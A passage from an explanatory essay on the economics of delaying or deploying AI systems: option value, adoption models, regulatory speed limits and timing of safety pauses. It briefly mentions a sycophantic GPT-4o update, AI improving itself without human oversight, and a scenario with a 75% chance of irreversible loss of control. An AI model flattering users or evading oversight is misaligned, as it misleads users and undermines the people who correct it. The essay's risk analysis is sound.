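| QWERTY keyboard | 1930s, when Dvorak promoted a rival | Nearly universal in English | Typists' training | Not reversed; about 100 hours of retraining per typist |
| Light-water reactors | 1966, about meltdowns in large plants | A handful running, dozens on order | Navy experience, suppliers, long-lived plants | Not reversed; total cost unknown |
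| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | Not yet on sale | Engines, refineries, industry-funded research | US: 23 years from the first EPA limits; roughly $0.5 billion a year for the 1985 cut |
| CFCs | 1974 | About 800,000 tonnes a year | Long-lived equipment, few substitutes | Wealthy countries: 22 years from the warning, 9 from the treaty; over $4 billion in aid |
| Internet cryptography | 1994 | A few thousand websites | Shared standards, old devices | Under way; the US government expected to spend about $7.1 billion on its own systems by 2035 |

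Warnings about gasoline, reactors and cryptography came when few people depended on each technology, so an earlier measurement would have added little. Gasoline regulation in 1926 lacked a longer study and an official with both the duty to run it and the power to stop sales in the meantime. Cryptography had no replacement ready in 1994, and developing one took another 30 years. Governments acted fastest on the uses of CFCs that already had substitutes, such as spray cans in 1978. Early testing of an AI model could fail in the same way if nobody has decided which result would stop the release, or if customers have no other model to switch to.

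Five famous cases can't show how often early warnings deserve action. Historians write about leaded gasoline because it went so badly, and hindsight makes it easy to pick Clark's letter out of all the warnings that officials received in 1922. Some warnings are mistaken. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the new diseases they feared never appeared. That pause did little harm, because researchers could resume the experiments.

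Entrenchment is also less common than these cases suggest. Liebowitz and Margolis list products that buyers abandoned quickly even though many people used them, such as the operating systems CP/M and DOS. To estimate how often a warning should stop a technology, researchers would have to list every product that drew a comparable warning in, say, the 1920s, and only then look up what happened to each one.

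## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

An early warning about a technology may be mistaken, and checking it takes time. Economists weigh the losses from this delay against the harm that checking might prevent. They start from option value, the gain from keeping a choice open.

Two papers introduced the idea that waiting has value before an irreversible step. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the development of wild land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that waits can still build the road next year, but it cannot get the old forest back once the road is built. Planners who ignore this difference and use only average forecasts will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

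### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the extreme case of a release that nobody can reverse. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe, in which case the release gains 10 units of benefit. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case the release loses 60. Releasing it now is worth

*0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3*

The result is positive, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor release. But suppose the developer could wait for a perfect test. The delay would cost a fifth of the gain, so a safe release would be worth 8 instead of 10, and the developer would never release a harmful model. Waiting is worth

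*0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2*

Waiting for the test result is better than deciding now by 4.2, so the developer should pay at most 4.2 for the test. Waiting helps because the developer can release the model if it passes and withhold it if it fails. The test does not change how likely the model is to be harmful.

Real tests miss things. If the test catches a share *c* of harmful models, waiting is worth

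*0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × (1 − c) × 60 = 1.2 + 6c*

This exceeds 3 only if *c* is above 0.3, so waiting beats immediate release only if the test catches more than 30% of harmful models. Even if a test catches half of the harmful models, waiting is worse than immediate release if the test wrongly rejects more than about 17% of the safe ones.

Even a perfect test isn't always worth the delay. If the chance of harm were 2% instead of 10%, releasing now would be worth 8.6 and waiting only 7.84. The two options are worth the same when the chance of harm is about 3.2%.

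Now suppose the developer hosts the model instead and could undo a harmful release for a total loss of 5. Releasing now would be worth

*0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5*

Releasing now is better than waiting for the perfect test if the total loss from a release that has to be reversed is 5. That total has to include any harm that happens before someone notices the problem, as well as what customers lose when the model is withdrawn. If slow detection raised the total to 25, releasing now would be worth 6.5 and waiting would be better again. The two options are equal at a loss of 18. A developer could therefore reduce the need for a long delay by making its releases easier to reverse.

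### What option value measures

The 7.2 comes partly from learning and partly from being able to release later. If the developer waited and learned nothing, a later release would be worth 7.2 − 6 = 1.2. Learning therefore adds 6, which is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense.

Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) clarifies that option value is the value of information on the condition that the decision-maker has not yet taken the irreversible step. This can be larger than what the information adds to the whole decision, and Fisher and Hanemann show in *Option Value* (1989) that it is never smaller. Without the test, the developer would release now and get 3. With it, the developer gets 7.2, so the test adds 7.2 − 3 = 4.2 to the whole decision.

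Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, define option value differently, as the net gain from being able to postpone, which is 4.2 in the example. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two concepts were equivalent, but Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that Mensink and Requate later showed they were not. Both lead to the same decision if people use them correctly. But an evaluator who tells the developer that the test is worth 6 overstates its benefit by 1.8, the loss from postponing a release without learning anything.

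Fisher and Hanemann also estimated option value for a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant regrows every year and is immune to several major corn viruses, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. In their partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefit of developing the land was $3.11 billion, compared with $0.76 billion for preserving it. Option value was still $328 million. Option value makes an irreversible step harder to justify but does not rule it out. In this case, development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

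### Dixit and Pindyck's investment threshold

The developer in the example gets all its news from one test. Companies often get news continuously, as prices and demand change. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) covers a company that can start a project at any time by paying a cost it can never recover. The company should wait until the project's value reaches

*V\* = I × β / (β − 1)*

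where

*β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)*

- *V\** is the value at which the company should invest.
- *I* is the unrecoverable cost.
- *r* is the risk-free interest rate.
- *δ* is the yearly return that the company misses by waiting, as a share of the project's value.
- *σ* is the volatility of that value, meaning the typical size of its unpredictable yearly changes.

Suppose an AI records system would cost a hospital group $10 million to install. The interest rate and the missed return are both 4%, and volatility is 20%. The term (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² is then zero and 2*r*/*σ*² is 2, so *β* = ½ + √2.25 = 2. The threshold is $10 million × 2/(2 − 1), or $20 million.

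An ordinary calculation would favor installing the system as soon as its value passed $10 million. Under Dixit and Pindyck's rule, the group should wait even if the system is worth $15 million today, because the value may fall and the group could not get its money back. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold, and a higher cost of waiting lowers it:

| Volatility | Return missed by waiting | Threshold |
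|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | $14.2 million |
| 20% | 4% | $20 million |
| 40% | 4% | $37.3 million |
| 20% | 12% | $12.3 million |

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes irreversible investment as especially sensitive to risk, and these figures show how strong the effect can be. But the formula is a better guide to the hospital's budget than to its patients' safety. It assumes that the value visibly rises and falls, whereas a hidden fault in a model stays the same until somebody finds it. It also leaves out any harm the hospital doesn't pay for.

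### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include harm to the public and ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector, such as education or banking, uses either the old technology or the new one. The new technology may or may not be the kind that causes a disaster. If a disaster comes, every sector that can switch back does so, but some cannot. Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology only if

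*αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − d)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]*

- *Qₙ* and *Qₒ* are the productivity of the new and old technologies, which grow at the rates *gₙ* and *gₒ*.
- *α* is how well the new technology suits the sector.
- *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive.
- *η* is the probability that the sector would be unable to switch back.
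- *d* is the yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of *Qₙ*.
- *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future.

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now, and the right side is the expected cost of getting stuck with it. If *η* is zero, the right side is zero however bad the disaster would be, so the sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive.

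This conclusion assumes that everyone notices the disaster at once and switches back immediately. In practice, even a fully reversible deployment has some expected loss, like the 5 in the earlier example.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster is expected to take 20 years to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 4%. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and more sectors adopt it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

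In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, mainly because they assume the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Suppose both technologies in a sector start with an output of 1 and the yearly damage would be 3. The chance of a disaster in the first year that leaves the sector stuck is about 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. With 2.6% growth, the loss from getting stuck would equal about 193 years of the sector's current output, so the expected loss is 0.96 years of output. With 3.8% growth, the loss would equal 1,050 years of output, and the expected loss rises to 5.25 years.

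With faster growth, a short delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, because more of the benefit lies far in the future. But faster growth can speed up adoption in the least dangerous sectors. With the same figures, the condition implies that these sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower one after about 18. The more dangerous sectors then take much longer to follow.

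The 60-year figure is sensitive to its assumptions. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, so damage that grows at 3.8% a year shrinks in present value by only about 0.2% a year, and damage centuries away counts heavily. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman also try damages that stay fixed as the technology improves. Adoption is then much faster, and faster growth speeds it up further.

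Acemoglu and Lensman think damages that grow with capability fit AI better. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can break into more systems. It is less obvious for doctors' loss of skill, because a doctor who stops practicing a skill may lose as much of it with a mediocre assistant as with an excellent one. A regulator would therefore need to estimate how each harm changes with capability before using their economic model to justify a long delay.

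Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms and terrible for democracy, so the platforms could be among the first to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single tax on all sectors cannot correct the order. A regulator can correct it by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while letting other sectors choose for themselves.

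### When waiting teaches too little

As Fisher notes, the option to postpone a decision has value only if people will learn something by waiting. They must also be willing to act on what they learn. If the developer in the first example will release the model whatever the test result, waiting is worth only 1.2 to it, even with an excellent test.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Laboratory research might work like this, but some problems appear only when many people use a system. The economist Joshua Gans has studied what changes when people learn about a technology by using it.

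Expecting to learn more later isn't always a reason to be more cautious now. Arrow and Fisher's result holds for a choice between doing something fully and not doing it at all. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that it doesn't always hold when people also choose how far to go. For example, a developer deciding how many people should get access to a hosted model this month might reasonably admit more if it expects much better monitoring next month, because it will then be better able to correct any problems.

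Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found an exact condition for products whose use may cause damage later. The prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike uncertainty, while prudence measures how much it makes them set aside for the future. For a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion *γ*, at consumption *x*, the condition becomes

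*(γ + 1)/x > 2γ/x, or γ < 1*

Economists often assume that *γ* is above 1. In that case, expecting to learn more later is a reason for less prevention now, because better-informed people will cope better with whatever damage they inherit and so need less protection in advance.

Economists disagree about how serious this limit is. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher conclude in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* that the case for caution holds more widely than most economists recognize. The dispute matters more for hosted models, where the developer can choose how many people get access, than for open weights, which a developer either publishes or doesn't.

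### Precautions that cannot be undone

Precautions can be irreversible too, as Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck pointed out about climate policy. If a country builds expensive equipment to cut emissions and then learns that the damage is smaller than it feared, it can't get the money back. This favors waiting, while the risk of permanent environmental damage favors acting early. The OECD also notes that spending on a policy may be irreversible, especially when it goes toward equipment with only one use.

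Suppose a health service worries that an AI system will weaken its doctors' skills. It could spend $200 million on separate clinics where doctors work without AI, or delay the system by three months while researchers run a trial. If the trial finds no loss of skill, the service can end the delay immediately, but it would struggle to recover the cost of the clinics. The delay is therefore the better first precaution, unless the doctors would lose their skills before the results arrived.

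If the perfect test in the earlier example required a laboratory that cost 5 units and had no other use, waiting would be worth 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, and the developer would do better to release now. If the same laboratory could test ten models, it would cost 0.5 per model, and waiting would be worth 6.7. A regulator can therefore make precaution cheaper by investing in equipment and staff it can use again.

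### Bostrom on the costs of delay

Delay can also cause permanent losses. If a diagnostic model would save ten lives a month, 30 people it could have saved would die during a three-month test, even if the model then passed.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that it could cure aging and raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, but that it might instead kill everyone. If the probability that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, *x* would have to be below 33%.

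The choice is not simply between launching now and never launching, because researchers can make the system safer in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

*t\* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p₀* is the initial risk of catastrophe and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months. At first, waiting reduces the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, but ordinary deaths cancel out about 1.9 points of that gain. The reduction shrinks as the risk falls, and after about eight months it no longer outweighs the deaths.

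| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People who value the future less should wait longer, because they give less weight to the centuries of extra life. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the delay from 8.1 months to 2.6 years.

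Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. Researchers will probably make faster progress on safety once they have the actual system to study, so a few months of pause at that point could be worth more than the same time earlier. In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly as they improve it. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date.

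However, a pause can become permanent. Leaders who reach the planned launch date might always prefer to wait a little longer. A government might also build a powerful enforcement system to maintain the pause and then keep that system. Bostrom lists many such dangers and does not recommend a particular policy.

The main weakness of Bostrom's analysis is that it counts only the interests of people alive today, and mostly the length and quality of their lives. Many people also want humanity to continue after them. The basic model also treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half the population, and many people would find one of these much worse than the other. Bostrom acknowledges that the analysis leaves out future generations, so the short delays it supports cannot settle the question alone. It is still a useful reminder that delay can do harm, especially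 when it holds back a medical system whose benefits are well established.

### The longtermist case against permanent lock-in

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a major moral priority. The lock-in that longtermists fear is that one group could use advanced AI to impose its values or its rule on everyone for thousands of years, or that humanity could die out. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped develop the view, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for keeping options open while people learn more about what is valuable.

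One option-value argument for waiting rests on a very long time horizon. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Reducing the chance of a permanent disaster by one percentage point would then be worth ten million years of flourishing, while a ten-year delay would lose only ten years. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003 and notes in the 2026 paper that very long delays can be best in theory if they reduce the risk of extinction.

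Much depends on whether future welfare should count less because it is distant. At the 4% discount rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a benefit 500 years away retains about two billionths of its value, which leaves almost nothing of the longtermist case. Longtermists reply that a person's suffering matters as much in 2500 as it does today. This seems ethically right, although people may still discount distant benefits because they are less certain.

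Another objection is that, with stakes this large, even a tiny, poorly supported probability could justify almost any delay. If each year of delay loses one year of flourishing, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk would justify waiting 1,000 years. Few people would accept this based on a guess, so the case for delay needs evidence that a particular release could cause permanent lock-in and that waiting would make this less likely. A slightly better chatbot is unlikely to meet that standard, but the case is much stronger for a system that could help a small group take control of a government, or improve itself without human oversight.

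The people who decide after a delay may be no wiser than those who would decide now. If a dictator takes power during the delay, keeping the option open could lead to a worse decision. Longtermists therefore have reason to care about who will decide and how easily others could correct them, as well as how long the delay lasts.

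## Learning by testing and learning by deploying

How much people learn during a delay depends on how they find out about harms. In learning by deploying, they find out from real use, and they learn faster when more people use the system. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume learning by waiting, in which people find out from laboratory tests and the passage of time, however widely the system is used.

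### Gans's two-period model

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares the two ways of learning. Society chooses how widely to deploy a system in one period, then chooses again in the next:

- *x* is the share deployed in the first period, from 0 to 1.
- *b* is the benefit of full deployment in each period.
- *d* is the damage in each period if the system turns out to be harmful. It is larger than *b*.
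- *µ* is the probability, at the start, that the system is harmful.
- *δ* is what a unit of benefit in the second period is worth today.

If the system is harmful, society discovers this by the end of the first period with probability *x*, so deploying to 40% of users gives a 40% chance of finding the harm. A safe system never causes a false alarm.

Gans uses only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 3, *µ* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.9. Full deployment for one period is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 on average. If nobody could learn anything, deploying fully in both periods would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

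If society can reverse the deployment, it should deploy fully at once. It is then certain to discover any harm and can withdraw a harmful system before the second period. The system is safe with a probability of 0.7, so the total value is

*0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.73*

Full deployment can make sense even when society expects to lose from it at first. If the chance of harm were 40%, the first period would lose 0.2 on average, but the second would add 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Full deployment remains worthwhile as long as

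*µ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)*

which is about 49% here. Gans's January 2024 draft prints *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would raise the limit to about 90%. This seems to be a slip, because the payoff in the draft's own proof gives *d* + *δb*. At a 60% chance of harm, for instance, full deployment would lose 0.44.

Now suppose society can expand the deployment but never shrink it. The second period can go three ways:

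- The system is safe, with probability 0.7. Society deploys it fully and gains 1.
- The system is harmful and nobody has noticed, with probability 0.3(1 − *x*). Society deploys it fully and loses 2.
- The system is harmful and people have found out, with probability 0.3*x*. Society stops expanding but is stuck with the share it has already deployed, and loses 2*x*.

The total value is therefore

*0.1x + 0.9[0.7 − 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x²] = 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x²*

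The value is highest, at 0.28, when the share of users with the system is *x* = 0.64/1.08, or about 59%. (The draft's printed formula for this share gives 77%, which is also inconsistent with the draft's own payoff.) Deploying to fewer people leaves too much of the harm undiscovered, while deploying to more leaves society unable to undo too much of it. If 59% of users have the system and no harm appears, the probability that it is harmful falls from 30% to about 15%, and society then deploys it to everyone.

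Irreversibility lowers the value from 0.73 to 0.28, so making the deployment reversible would be worth 0.45 to society. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommends changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption easier to reverse.

Gans also considers spending to limit the damage, such as on better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. Such spending makes learning by deploying less valuable, because it leaves less harm to avoid. In the reversible example, learning adds 0.54 to the value of full deployment. If society could cut the damage from 3 to 2, learning would add only 0.27.

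### Adding a laboratory test

Gans analyzes laboratory learning separately from learning by deploying. The prospect of laboratory results can justify delaying an irreversible deployment, but it doesn't change how much society should deploy in the first period when deployment is reversible.

A developer would normally use both ways of learning together. The following calculation extends Gans's model to allow this and is not in the paper. Suppose a laboratory test catches half of harmful systems during the first period, independently of how many people use them. A harmful system now escapes notice only if both the test and real use miss it, which has a probability of 0.5(1 − *x*). People discover the harm with probability 0.5 + 0.5*x*. If the deployment is irreversible, its value is

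*0.1x + 0.9[0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5(1 − x) − 0.6(0.5 + 0.5x)x] = 0.36 + 0.1x − 0.27x²*

The best share is now 0.1/0.54, or about 19%, and the value rises to 0.37. Because the test does much of the work of finding harms, society has less reason to expose people in order to learn. A better test lowers the share further:

| Harmful systems the test catches | Best share to deploy in the first period | Value |
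|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.28 |
| 25% | 46% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 19% | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| All | 0% | 0.63 |

If the test catches more than about 59% of harmful systems, society should wait for the result before deploying anything. Even a perfect test is worth less than reversibility, because waiting means giving up the first period's benefit of 0.1.

If the deployment is reversible and would reveal every harm, the same test adds nothing. But harms that build up slowly can stay hidden even after full deployment. For example, a medical assistant that weakens doctors' skills over five years could spread to every hospital in the first year without anyone noticing a problem.

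For other harms, it is too pessimistic to assume that detection rises in proportion to deployment. One percent of ChatGPT's users is millions of people, enough to reveal a common fault. If deploying to 10% of users revealed 90% of harms, an irreversible deployment at that scale would be worth 0.54 even without a laboratory test, nearly twice the 0.28 in the original example.

Gans expects laboratory learning to work best when laboratory conditions resemble those in use, as with drugs or building materials. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. A short classroom study might find that students make less effort when AI can write their essays, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that appear over several years, and so delay a useful system. Conversely, a social media algorithm could look harmless in a short test but change how people behave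 once millions use it.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is mixed evidence for learning by deploying. The problem became clear only after the full rollout, which seems to favor wide deployment, but OpenAI's small trial failed partly because it measured whether people liked the answers. Measuring the right thing in a small trial is better than deploying more widely, which exposes more people to the problem.

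### Speed limits on deployment

In Gans's model, one planner decides for everyone and counts all the harm. In practice, a company usually controls the deployment, knows more about the system than the regulator, and bears only part of the damage. In the irreversible example without the laboratory test, a company that counts only half of society's loss from a harmful system would deploy fully in the first period, and society would get 0.19 instead of 0.28.

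Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that a regulator could use without knowing what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. They allow people to learn both by deploying and by waiting. In each period *t*, the company chooses a level *ℓₜ*, such as the share of hospitals using a system, and it can never go back to a lower one. The regulator sets a cap *Lₜ* and charges a tax *φₜ*:

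*φₜ = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ Lₜ, and φₜ = ∞ if ℓₜ > Lₜ*

The company pays nothing below the cap, and no profit could justify going above it. To set the caps, the regulator works out how it would deploy the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. It chooses the levels that maximize

*E[V(p₁, ℓ₁) + βV(p₂, ℓ₂) + β²V(p₃, ℓ₃) + …], with ℓₜ never falling*

Here *V* is the expected benefit to society in one period, *pₜ* is the current probability that the technology is beneficial, and *β* discounts later periods. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. The cap follows a similar pattern in Gans's irreversible example, where it is 59% in the first period, then rises to 100% if nobody has found harm or stays at 59% if somebody has.

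Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. They compare rules by how well society does under the least favorable combination of what the company learns and how much of the harm it ignores. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology itself, because the company might know nothing extra. The speed limit always achieves at least this much.

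If the company expands to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stays below the cap, it has a reason to hold back, such as bad news of its own or the hope of learning more before it expands. The company is keener to expand than society is, so when it has a strong enough reason to hold back, its restraint also benefits society.

Suppose an expansion would gain society 10 if the technology is beneficial and cost it 10 if it is harmful. The company's payoff would include the full gain but only half the loss. Ignoring any later learning, society would want to stop once the chance of harm passed 50%, while the company would stop only at about 67%. If the company privately learned that the chance was 70%, it would stop, and society would be better off. If it learned that the chance was 60%, it would carry on, and the cap would limit how far it went.

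A steady tax on expansion doesn't offer the same protection. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied an earlier version of the problem, in which learning comes only from deploying. They found that under such a tax, a company that sees no disaster can become optimistic enough to keep going at each step, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. The resulting losses have no upper limit. This pattern is plausible when a harm is rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic, because every month without a disaster looks like evidence of safety.

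The 2026 paper's second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the rule. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one among the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A company therefore can't gain by pushing ahead and waiting for the regulator to give in.

These results depend on several assumptions:

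- The technology is either beneficial or harmful. Wider deployment always helps in one case and always hurts in the other.
- Nobody can undo a deployment.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company's payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's payoff, so it gives relatively more weight to large gains and less to losses.
- The regulator can see how far the company has gone and can enforce the cap.

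The fourth assumption excludes a company that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. Such a company might deploy a useful system too slowly, and a cap would not correct that. The assumption of irreversibility fits hospitals that rebuild their procedures around a model better than it fits a chatbot that the provider can roll back in a day.

The rule with the best guarantee does not necessarily give the best average result. A regulator that knew how a company learned might do better with a rule designed for that company. A regulator that collects no evidence of its own has no basis for raising the cap, however much the company learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

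### When to pause for safety research

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a system safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their speed limit still works if a harmful technology can become safe over time, provided the regulator accounts for this when setting the caps. But they don't estimate how long the research would take.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when AI developers should pause for safety research. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) Its scenario uses numbers based on judgment, not measurement. Most of the important ones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, where the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting AI, offered them as examples.

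The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. A foreign rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can be delayed by at most 12 months. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes were 5% to 10%.

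Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none had happened yet. Some of it comes from operating the current model, and some from moving to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second source of danger, since people are still using the current model. If development later resumes along the same path, the value of one month's pause is roughly

*m × A − w*

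where *m* is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.386 (which corresponds to the 75% chance) and *w* is 0.002. A month's pause therefore removes about 0.117 of hazard, or more than 8% of the total.

The value of pausing falls as development continues and becomes negative after month 15.9. By then, there is less danger left to prevent, and the current model is dangerous enough that using it for another month adds more risk than the research removes.

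Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, matching the AI Futures Project's example. The model therefore doesn't show that a pause would work in reality. It is more useful for comparing pauses at different times.

The AI Futures Project argues, like Bostrom, that slowing down late is worth more, because smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests this argument with a 12-month pause in which developers move their capability research computing into safety research:

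| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

Starting a pause much later is best only if stronger models make research more productive and early findings also lose much of their value. Even then, the gain is modest, because the later pause would cut the risk by 47.9 points and an immediate one would cut it by 44.8. Nobody has measured either effect, so whether to pause early or late remains an open question.

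A late pause can also break a regulator's promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling. In Gan's scenario the ceiling is 0.0492, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe a month across three companies. At full speed, developers pass it in month 13.1. Pausing in month 14 may reduce the danger in month 20, but by then the hazard has been above the ceiling for nearly a month, and the pause can't undo a catastrophe that happened in that time.

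Gan therefore requires a pause to pass three checks. The hazard must stay below the ceiling before the pause and during it, and the research must be enough to keep it below when development resumes. With a much looser ceiling of 0.15 and the technology in the last row of the table, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 pass all three. Researchers learn too little about the final models from an earlier pause, and a later one starts after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling.

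Under the original ceiling, no 12-month pause of this type works. With the technology in the last row, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. Under the scenario's main assumptions, developers could still keep both promises by spending a year only on safety research, then resuming development while putting all their spare computing power into safety. This plan works only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Below 57%, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, because there isn't enough time for the research.

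Slowing development without useful safety research can increase the danger. Gan considers a rule that reserves most computing for customers and safety work, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. If the safety work achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use longer before the scenario ends. Gan assumes the danger stops when development finishes, which makes slower development look worse than it would if the finished system stayed dangerous.

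### Choosing between early deployment and delay

The case for early deployment is strongest when a harm depends on how people respond to AI and the deployment is easy to undo. Nobody can fully measure in a laboratory how a writing assistant will change schools or the job market. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about them. Early deployment also brings the benefits sooner.

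One country's early deployment can teach others, too. If Denmark introduces an AI tutor in its schools, Norway can study the results before deciding. But Norway then has a reason to let Denmark take the risk, and if every country waits for another to go first, nobody learns. Gans suggests that countries will probably learn too little as a result. Countries could agree to try different systems and share the results.

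The case for delay is strongest when a laboratory test can find the harm and the deployment is permanent. Publishing a model's weights to find out whether terrorists can use them would be a terrible experiment, because the weights could not be recalled after a bad result. A delay can also give defenders a head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which selected defenders get an open-weight model before everyone else. A longer delay makes them more likely to be ready by the release, but each extra month adds less. If defenders need six months on average, the paper's formula gives them a 39% chance of being ready after three months, 63% after six and 86% after a year.

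To choose between learning by testing and learning by deploying, a regulator needs to know how many harmful systems its tests would catch. It could estimate this by running the tests on older models whose faults are now known, including the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The estimate would probably be too high, since researchers often design tests in response to past failures. The regulator could also check how many people were using each system in past incidents when someone first noticed the harm. If the number is usually a few thousand, the regulator would learn almost as much from a small deployment as from a large one.

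The most important fact is how much of the deployment people could still undo after discovering a harm. In Gans's example, someone who puts the chance of harm at 5% and someone who puts it at 45% should both support full deployment if it is reversible. If it is irreversible and there is no laboratory test, full deployment is justified at a 20% chance of harm, but only 59% of it at 30% and none at 40%. Small disagreements about risk then lead to very different decisions, so a better risk estimate is worth much more before an irreversible deployment than before a reversible one.

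## How long it takes to detect a harm

The two periods in Gans's model have no specified length. In a real deployment the length matters, because detecting a harm, deciding what to do and undoing the deployment must all happen within the reversal window.

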